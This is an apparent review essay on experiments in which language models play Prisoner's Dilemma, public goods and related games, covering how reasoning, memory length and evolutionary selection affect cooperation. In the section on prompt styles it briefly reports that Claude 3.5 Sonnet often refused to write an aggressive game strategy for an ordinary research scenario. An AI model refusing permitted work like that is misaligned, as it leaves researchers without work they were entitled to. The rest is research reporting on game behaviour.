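| Models | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
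|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The Claude and Qwen comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning, because each uses one model with its thinking mode off and on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in many other ways. With thinking on, Qwen went from always cooperating to never cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. So reasoning can eliminate cooperation in a single decision, but it doesn't always do so.

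Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, write out a set number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% at fifteen steps, with most of the drop occurring by five or six. In one trial with five steps, the model's reasoning ended with considering uncertainty and maximising its self-interest, although the prompt had given it no goal. Some of the effect may therefore come from a goal the model adopts while reasoning, rather than from better calculation.

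The prompts also described "future interaction" as uncertain, so a cooperating model could have been allowing for later rounds. When Pal and colleagues ruled out any further interaction, GPT-4o defected in all 50 answers, which suggests that it can recognise a single round without a long chain of reasoning. Li and Shirado also always made the cooperative move Option A, and they acknowledge that a preference for certain positions could affect the results.

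Reasoning also made models less likely to give up points to punish a partner. In a separate game, the model had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and could then give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. The reasoning version did this less often in all five pairs. This may not carry over to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can punish by defecting without giving up points in that round.

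As a possible explanation, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback encourages giving, while reasoning methods come partly from work on competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They don't test this explanation, and Claude's result shows that a model can reason at length without becoming selfish.

### Groups that play together repeatedly

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740.

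These figures must be gains over contributing nothing, because four players who never contribute still keep 4,000 points between them. The largest possible gain is also 4,000, so GPT-4o achieved 98% of it and o1 about 19%. Including the 4,000 points they could have kept anyway, the groups finished with about 7,900 and 4,700 points, a smaller relative gap than in the published figures.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% at the start to below 50% at the end. Such a decline is harder to prevent in a group than in a pair, because a player who punishes one free-rider by withholding contributions also hurts everyone else.

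Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave groups a way to punish individuals. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. The group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. In each round, players chose whether to join a group with sanctions, whose members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

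| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's explanations openly recommended free-riding. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The evidence is weak because o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview were each run only once.

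At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. It earned 37.0 tokens a round, compared with 43.7 at low effort and the 40 that a group earns when nobody contributes. Punishments probably explain the loss, since each one destroys four tokens in total.

Llama 3.3 ranked first, but it cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games, so ranking models by one game can also be misleading.

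### Recent models defect without reasoning too

If reasoning were the main cause of lower cooperation, a recent model should cooperate when it answers without reasoning first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was run both with and without reasoning.

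In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its answers, but in only about 20% of them in the public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether it reasoned or not.

This is evidence that reasoning isn't the whole cause, but it comes mostly from Gemini. Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o aren't reasoning models, but Tewolde and colleagues asked both to reason in writing before choosing. They also told every model to maximise its own points. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defect.

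These differences may explain why Qwen3-30B always cooperated without reasoning in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma but defected in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, who also used a later version of the model. They suggest that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, switching reasoning off would not remove its influence. This is speculative, but people outside the companies would find it hard to rule out.

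### Four ways to restore cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues next changed the rules of the games to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They compared four methods:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round, and see the last three rounds. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, GRIM can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is at least 50%.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see what the new partner did before. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
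- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them. A good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then earns 2 points if the other player also delegates, while refusing and defecting earns 1.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments in advance. If anyone who defects against a cooperator has to pay that player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

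The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table gives average scores over all four games, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everybody defects and 1 is what they earn if everybody cooperates. The last column is from a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

| Method | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
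| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation between selfish players, although those that depend on further rounds need the chance of such rounds to be high enough. The large differences in practice must therefore come from how the models handle these mechanisms.

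Reputation worked worst, and more information made it less effective. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. The same models did much better with a fixed partner, so indifference to future points can't fully explain the problem.

Reasoning did no harm under repetition, the most relevant method here. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. The other models' explanations mostly cited their own points, both when they defected in single rounds and when they cooperated under the new rules. The same selfish aim can thus lead to either move, depending on whether the partner can respond later.

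One model can exploit another even when the average score is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, which is more than the score for full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. Contracts can transfer points between players, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous.

### Longer records of past rounds

How a model plays repeated games also depends on how much of the past it can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. They prompted the models to maximise their long-run points and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. They ran each setting three times, with the model either writing out its reasoning or giving only its move.

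A longer history reportedly reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, but only two of these were in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives cooperation rates in that game for the two models involved and for Llama 3.3.

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 87% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 59% | 71% | 31% | 25% |
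| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B, no reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 82% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

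GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, stopped cooperating whether or not it wrote out its reasoning, but with reasoning it stopped at a much shorter history. With five rounds visible, it cooperated 36% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. OpenAI built this model to reason before answering, so asking for only a move may not have fully prevented reasoning. The other four models, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder, cooperated 100% of the time or very close to it once they could see a single past round, as Llama 3.3 did.

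Reasoning had its most consistent effect when no history was visible. All seven models cooperated at least 87% of the time without reasoning, but only 3–82% of the time with it. Defecting was the better choice in this setting because neither player could respond to the other's moves. But the models had less reason to conclude this, because the prompt still included a statement that the other player would see their moves in later rounds.

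When at least one previous round was visible, cooperating was advantageous, and reasoning no longer reduced cooperation in five of the seven models. A player who understood the game would behave in roughly this way.

The results are less reassuring in the trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it, and its average score fell from 10 points a round to 4.7. The game had a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so cooperation was clearly worth keeping.

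Liu and colleagues highlight such cases by choosing, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Their tables cover 28 combinations with 80 rounds visible. Cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17 of these, higher in four and the same in seven. Many of the differences are only a few percentage points. In the public goods game, Gemma 3's cooperation rose from 0% without reasoning to 53% with it.

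### Does an old defection crowd out the future?

Liu and colleagues propose that longer memory can reduce cooperation because a defection stays in the record for many rounds, so the model reasons more about the past and less about future gains. Suppose each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds. A record of one round then contains a defection about 2% of the time, while a record of 80 rounds contains one about 80% of the time. A model that retaliates against any defection in its record would therefore retaliate far more often with the longer record.

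A model can cooperate 100% of the time without being forgiving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3.3 played against a copy of itself that never defected first, so it had practically no defections to forgive, and the long record of cooperation gave it no reason to defect.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation in four ways.

The researchers compared the frequency of words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", with that of words about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds visible, future words made up 50% of the two groups' total in combinations that stayed cooperative and 34% in the rest. GPT-OSS-20B also used 57% fewer cooperative words with 80 rounds visible than with two, while words about betrayal and risk did not increase. But players who are cooperating have more reason to write "mutual cooperation", so the change in wording could be a result of the breakdown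 in cooperation as much as a cause.

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the printed prompts label the cooperative move A0 in all three games, so the model could have achieved these results by learning to choose A0. A fourth game is a better test because its cooperative move is A3, and cooperation there rose from 17% to 96%. Liu and colleagues don't report how the trained model plays against an opponent that always defects (ALLD), so it may have become easier to exploit.

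In the trust game, the researchers kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The content of the record therefore matters, not just its length. This doesn't show that the models had been overreacting, because a player who returns cooperation should also cooperate more after a friendlier record.

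One experiment paired a player who saw two rounds of history with one who saw 80. In the trust game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 32% of the time with the short memory and 4% with the long one. But the first player, who has less to gain by defecting, always had the short memory, so the difference in roles may explain some of the gap.

The replacement test is the most convincing of the four. It fits the idea that past defections lead to more defection, but not the stronger claim that long memory is harmful in itself. A longer record can also increase cooperation, as in the experiments by Fontana and colleagues, where Llama 2 resumed cooperating with an opponent that always defected.

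### What a model considers before it retaliates

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined a model's reasoning traces. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, play 250 games of 30 rounds against the five fixed strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and showed the last ten rounds.

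Researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured its guess about the opponent and its choice of move. They also removed sentences one at a time to see which ones affected the rest. Before moving, the model typically reviews the record, forms and checks a guess about the opponent, and calculates the expected points.

The table shows the chance of defecting before any reasoning and after all of it.

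| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Better long-run move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 27% | 83% | Defect |
| ALLD | 34% | 94% | Defect |
| RANDOM | 32% | 87% | Defect |
| TFT | 29% | 65% | Cooperate |

Reasoning made defection more likely against all four opponents. Defection was the better move against ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM, whose play doesn't depend on the model's. Against TFT it was a mistake, because cooperating for all 30 rounds earns 90 points, while constant defection earns 34.

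Reasoning raised the chance of the best move against GRIM from 41% to 88%, but this makes the model's play look better than it was. The best move is usually to defect only because the model's own first defection, which hurt its score most, has already made GRIM defect for the rest of the game.

Against tit-for-tat (TFT), the model misidentified its opponent by the end of almost half the rounds. In 94.6% of those cases, it had identified TFT earlier in its reasoning. In one tenth-round example, the model settled on TFT for about 17 sentences, then reread one of its own earlier defections and changed its mind. From then on, it was more likely to defect.

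Once both players have defected for ten rounds, the visible record looks the same whether the opponent is playing TFT or ALLD. One cooperative move would show which it is, because only TFT would cooperate in the next round. Against ALLD, that move would lose the model only 1 point. Instead, the model's confidence rose over time whether or not it was right, and its chance of defecting against TFT rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

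Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas missing from the written reasoning by translating the model's activations into the words they made more likely. Words about being a victim appeared early in the reasoning and then faded, while words about risk and "forever" became more common towards the end. In one round against TFT, "exploit" appeared in the activations 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before it appeared in the text. Words about punishment were more common against RANDOM, TFT and GRIM than against ALLC and ALLD. The researchers think such ideas guide the decision but are not its only cause. They did not test whether removing them would make the model more forgiving.

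### When reasoning pays

A rough calculation puts the benefits and costs on the same scale. Suppose the model had defected at the rates in the last table in every round, regardless of the record. Reasoning would then save it about 0.6 points a round against ALLD and 0.8 against RANDOM, and gain it 1.1 against ALLC by exploiting it. Against TFT, a player who cooperates with a fixed probability *p* averages

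1 + 3*p* − *p*²

points a round, so reasoning would lower its score from about 2.6 to 1.9. Whether this model gains by reasoning therefore depends mainly on how many of its partners reciprocate.

Reasoning thus protects a model best when its opponent's moves don't depend on its own. It destroys valuable cooperation when the model wrongly treats a retaliating partner as hostile or a long partnership as a single round. Neither mistake is inevitable, since most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma while reasoning, and the newer models that de Melo and colleagues studied did so against generous opponents.

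These experiments don't explain why newer models as a group would defect more. Comparing models such as GPT-4o and o1 can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in training, and telling models to maximise points mixes the effect of reasoning with that of a selfish goal. Games between copies of the same model can't show whether a cooperative model would defend itself against a hostile opponent. A better test would be to have one recent model play TFT, GRIM, ALLD and ALLC in games with an unknown ending, with reasoning on and off, and with and without an instruction to maximise points.

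## What happens when populations of model players are put through selection

The experiments so far measure how a model scores against a given set of opponents. That set would change over time if users dropped agents that score badly and copied those that score well. Several researchers have simulated this kind of selection to find out which behaviour would spread.

### Winning matches and losing ground

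A strategy can win every match against cooperators and still become rarer. In a population of eight ALLD and four TFT players where every pair plays ten rounds, ALLD beats TFT 14 to 9 in each match. But each TFT player also earns 30 points with each of the other three, so it finishes with 162 points, while each ALLD player finishes with 126. With only two TFT players among the twelve, each still scores 120 points to each ALLD player's 118. TFT's advantage depends on retaliation, because four ALLC players in their place would score 90 points each and the ALLD players 270.

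Exploiting others also earns a player fewer points when there are fewer players to exploit. In a public goods game run by Tewolde and colleagues, Qwen3-30B, which defected occasionally, ranked second when all the models were equally common, but fell to second to last after simulated selection had made the better-scoring models more common.

Selection doesn't necessarily raise the average score either. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports average payoffs per round for models with three different personas in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The benevolent persona scored highest against every type of opponent, though against neutral opponents it scored only 0.01 points more than the neutral persona did. Benevolent players would therefore tend to replace neutral ones, but this would lower the average score, because two benevolent players averaged only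 1.90 points each, compared with 2.33 for two neutral players.

### From written strategies to a Moran process

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, combined strategies written by language models with a standard simulation of selection. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as follows:

1. Ask the model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, written in ordinary language. The researchers call these three dispositions attitudes.
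2. Have GPT-4o turn every strategy into computer code, whichever model wrote it, and check the code for safety.
3. Create a population of 12 players, each with one attitude. The population has either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral ones.
4. Have every player meet every other in a match of 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random.
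5. Pick one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total points. The copy replaces a player picked at random.
6. Repeat the last two steps until all 12 players have the same attitude.

This copying and replacing is called a Moran process, after the mathematician Patrick Moran, who introduced it in 1958 to study genetics. A player with 10% more points than another is only 10% more likely to be copied, so luck matters a great deal in a population of 12, and researchers have to run the process many times. The share of runs in which an attitude takes over the population estimates its fixation probability, as *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) explains for a similar simulation.

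The attitudes become more or less common but never change, unlike the evolving personas in Suzuki and Arita's work. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) also points out that players in a Moran process inherit their strategies rather than choose them. People choose their software, so the process is a rather crude model of a market for agents.

Willis and colleagues used three prompt styles. The default prompt describes the game directly. The "refine" prompt also asks the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The "prose" prompt first presents the dilemma as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and asks for a plan before mentioning any game. One scenario was originally about academic scientists who could share or hide their findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

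### GPT-4o at the tipping point

With the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. When two cooperative strategies played each other, they earned 3.00 each, while two aggressive ones earned 1.81 each.

In a population with eight aggressive players, these average payoffs add up to 21.37 points for an aggressive player over its eleven matches and 21.38 for a cooperative player. Neither attitude has an advantage at the start, so the result should be close to chance. Aggressive players started as 67% of the population and took over in 66% of 100 runs.

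In runs without noise that started with four players of each attitude, aggressive players took over 4–19% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies do badly while in a minority, because the other players earn 3 points a round from each other.

### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each condition 500 times. Each company's own model wrote the code, so differences between companies could partly reflect how well their models program.

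To compare the attitudes, he divides the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies by that of its cooperative ones, giving equal weight to opponents of each attitude. Claude's payoffs per round with the default prompt were:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.000 | 1.893 | 1.861 | 1.585 |
| Cooperative | 1.890 | 2.982 | 2.988 | 2.620 |

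Claude's aggressive strategies earned about 40% less than its cooperative ones (1.585 versus 2.620). They also did worse against opponents of each of the three attitudes, so no mix of these opponents would have favoured aggression.

The ratio poorly predicts what happens when most players are aggressive, because it gives aggressive opponents a weight of only one third. The points each attitude would score in the actual starting population predict this better. The table, calculated from the published payoffs, shows a cooperative player's lead over an aggressive one when eight of the twelve players are aggressive.

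| Model, default prompt | Payoff ratio | Cooperative player's lead | Runs won by aggressive players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.605 | 66% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.454 | 52% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514 | 39% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.809 | 20% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies were the weakest by the ratio, but Claude's aggressive strategies won the fewest runs. Claude's cooperative strategies earned 1.89 points a round from aggressive opponents, compared with 1.07 for GPT-5.4 Mini's. Scores against aggressive opponents matter most when there are eight of them.

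Cooperation may thus spread because a model writes poor aggressive strategies, not because it is reluctant to exploit others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other and earned 1 point a round, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated 41% of the time and earned 1.99.

### Reading the results against chance

If all attitudes scored equally, the population would change only by chance, which is called drift. Each of the 12 original players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. For eight aggressive players, that is 8/12, or 67%. If aggressive players won 60% of runs, they would have done worse than expected from drift alone, despite winning a majority.

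The next table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive players won, in the order default / prose / refine. With noise, each chosen move has a 10% chance of switching to the opposite move. The last two rows come from Willis and colleagues' 100 runs per condition.

| | Four of each | Four of each, noise | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected from drift* | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
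| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 24 / 28 / 29 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 20 / 40 / 36 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 31 / 36 / 32 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 14 / 31 / 25 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |
| GPT-4o | 14 / 13 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 28 | 66 / 35 / 49 | 59 / 60 / 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 14 / 16 | 15 / 17 / 37 | 36 / 41 / 50 | 41 / 61 / 60 |

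The highest figure, 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a modest excess over drift. Suppose aggressive players always scored *r* times as many points as the rest. Starting from eight of twelve, they would take over with probability

(1 − *r*⁻⁸) / (1 − *r*⁻¹²).

This gives 77% when *r* is about 1.09, an advantage of 9%. Claude's 60% with the default prompt corresponds to a disadvantage of about 5%. With 500 runs, chance can move a result near 67% by about 4 points either way, so both differences are probably real. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70% is within that margin of 67%. With 100 runs the margin is about 9 points, so most of the older models' results in the last column can't be distinguished from drift.

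Zúñiga Bolívar's main finding is that, without noise and with equal starting numbers, cooperative players won more runs than neutral or aggressive players in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Small differences could change this count, because neutral strategies usually play almost exactly like cooperative ones. In Claude's default result, cooperative and neutral players each won 49% of runs, and a handful of runs decided which came first. The first column of the table is stronger evidence, because aggressive players won less than 33% of runs in all 12 combinations.

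He also concludes that Claude hardly changed between versions, because aggressive players won 2% of the balanced runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for 3.5 Sonnet. But with eight aggressive players, the figures were 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for 3.5 Sonnet, which is a substantial change. The newer version's aggressive strategies did worse, although different models wrote the code, which could also have contributed to the difference.

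Using 500 runs reduces the uncertainty from drift, but every run uses the same 75 written strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar didn't ask the models for a second set, which could produce different results.

### Noise and second thoughts

Aggressive players won more often with noise than without it for every newer model, with every prompt and both starting populations. When the starting population had eight aggressive players, their average win rate across the twelve combinations of model and prompt rose from 42% without noise to 65% with it.

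Without noise, two TFT players earn 3 points each per round. With noise, one accidental defection starts a series of retaliations that ends only with another accident. In a long match, all four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Two ALLD players rise from 1 point to 1.29 because they sometimes cooperate by accident. Noise therefore shrinks the advantage of cooperating from 2 points a round to less than 1.

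Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also hides aggression, since a player can't tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. Noise lowered the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies particularly sharply. With the default prompt, two of its cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points each without noise and 2.07 with it, while GPT-4o's fell only from 3.00 to 2.62.

Noise mostly removed aggressive players' disadvantage without giving them a large advantage, which explains why so many results in the last column are close to 67%.

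Zúñiga Bolívar finds tentative signs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles noise better than the older 3.5 Sonnet. Noise lowered the share of runs won by cooperative players by an average of 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for 3.5 Sonnet, a difference he doesn't consider statistically reliable. But this measure ignores neutral players. Noise also raised the share won by aggressive players, by an average of 17 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the newer model handles noise worse.

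Letting a model refine its strategies had a less consistent effect. It raised the payoff ratio of all four newer models, with the largest increase for Claude, from 0.605 to 0.913. With eight aggressive players and no noise, Claude's aggressive players won 59% of runs after refinement, up from 12%. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that asking for better strategies may therefore make aggressive outcomes more likely.

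However, the players that took over were much less aggressive. When two of Claude's aggressive strategies played each other after refinement, each averaged 2.43 points a round, compared with 1.00 before and 3.00 for full cooperation, so a population of them would be far better off than a population of the original aggressive players. For GPT-4o, refinement reduced the share of runs won by aggressive players from 66% to 49%, because its cooperative strategies improved even more against aggressive opponents, from 1.55 to 2.53 points a round.

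### Four Chinese laboratories

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). This time GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code for every strategy, so differences in programming skill could not explain differences between the companies. The table again gives the percentage of runs won by aggressive players, in the order default / prose / refine.

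| | Four of each | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 13 / 16 | 37 / 48 / 44 | 75 / 72 / 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 14 / 12 | 19 / 36 / 43 | 77 / 67 / 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 18 / 13 | 17 / 57 / 38 | 59 / 63 / 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 21 / 23 | 45 / 70 / 55 | 72 / 80 / 66 |

With the default prompt and equal starting numbers, the average was 5% for both the Chinese models and the four Western models. Over all three prompts, it was about 13% for both groups. These averages show no sign of a general difference between Chinese and Western models.

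Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively sorts the four into a pair that resists aggressive takeovers, Kimi and Qwen, and a pair that doesn't, DeepSeek and GLM. But the grouping depends on conditions, since Qwen's 77% with noise was the second-highest figure in the table. Prompt wording also matters at least as much as the company. With eight aggressive players and no noise, Kimi's figure rose from 17% with the default prompt to 57% with the prose prompt, a larger gap than between any two companies with the default prompt.

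Qwen's default result also draws on very little variety, because all 25 of its aggressive strategies defected practically every time and were in effect the same strategy.

To check whether the choice of programmer mattered, he had DeepSeek V4 rewrite the code for 8 of the 75 strategies in each set. The share of runs won by aggressive players changed by at most 4 percentage points. But cooperative players came first in nine of the twelve combinations, up from six, which confirms that this count is unreliable. Replacing all of the code, rather than a tenth of it, might have a larger effect.

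### Evolution with live play

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros had models choose each move during play instead of writing a strategy in advance. The population also contained ten classical programs. Most of the tournaments began with 24 players, two of each kind, and had five phases. In each phase every player played every other, and a match had a fixed chance of ending after each round.

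Between phases, the researchers multiplied the number of players of each kind by the squared ratio of that kind's score to the average, then rounded the result. Squaring strengthens selection, so a kind that scores 10% above average should grow by 21%.

The newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, differed most when the stopping chance was highest:

| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | Gemini players at the end | GPT-4o mini players at the end |
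|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

At a 75% stopping chance, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, which is too short for even the threat of permanent retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini switched to defection and exploited the players who still cooperated. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. Gemini took over the population, and the only other survivors were eight copies of a program that plays TFT but opens with a defection. From then on, almost every player earned only 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

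The description of Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as trusting is based largely on this tournament. At a 10% stopping chance, Gemini and GPT-4o mini cooperated about equally often, and of the two, only GPT-4o mini gained a player. Gemini was still less forgiving, returning to cooperation in 3% of cases after the other player exploited it, compared with 16% for GPT-4o mini.

At a 25% stopping chance, the population with the newer models didn't change over the five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as a stable balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies, but their rounding rule could also produce it. A kind of player with two members gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller differences don't change the population, however many times the researchers repeat the phase.

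In the last tournament, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku each began with four players, alongside four random players and four copies of a program that guesses its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini ended with six players, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

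Zúñiga Bolívar cites this study as independent support for his finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most aggressive of his four models. The support is weak because his experiment measured strategies that Gemini wrote when asked to be aggressive. With the default prompt and equal starting numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 2% of runs, the same share as Claude's and GPT-5.4 Mini's.

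Another experiment produced a different ranking of companies. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Vallinder and Hughes had models play a donor game, in which players give up resources to benefit others, for ten generations. The best half of each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. But the newcomers wrote new strategies in every generation, so the way a model rewrites advice could have changed cooperation even without selection. A control group with survivors picked at random would separate the two effects. The Moran experiments don't have this problem, because drift provides a known baseline. Affonso's rates for direct play rank the companies in yet another order.

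### Hundreds of players

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from pairs to groups and reached a much gloomier result. Six models wrote strategies with one of two attitudes, collective or exploitative, for three games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and splits them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the players contribute.
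- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that recovers poorly if they take too much.

The population started as 512 simulated users, split equally among the combinations of model and attitude. The program repeatedly sorted them into groups of four or 64 to play. In each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their strategies, and the rest copied a model and attitude from others, favouring those with high payoffs. A tenth of the copies then changed at random. The researchers repeated this for up to 200 generations and ran 100 simulations for each game and group size.

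The table shows which attitude won and how much of the possible gain from cooperation the final population achieved.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative, 20% | Exploitative, 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative, 52% | Exploitative, 20% |
| Common pool | Collective, 73% | Exploitative, 5% |

Exploitative strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 won in most conditions. They defected consistently and so gained from every group that still contained cooperators.

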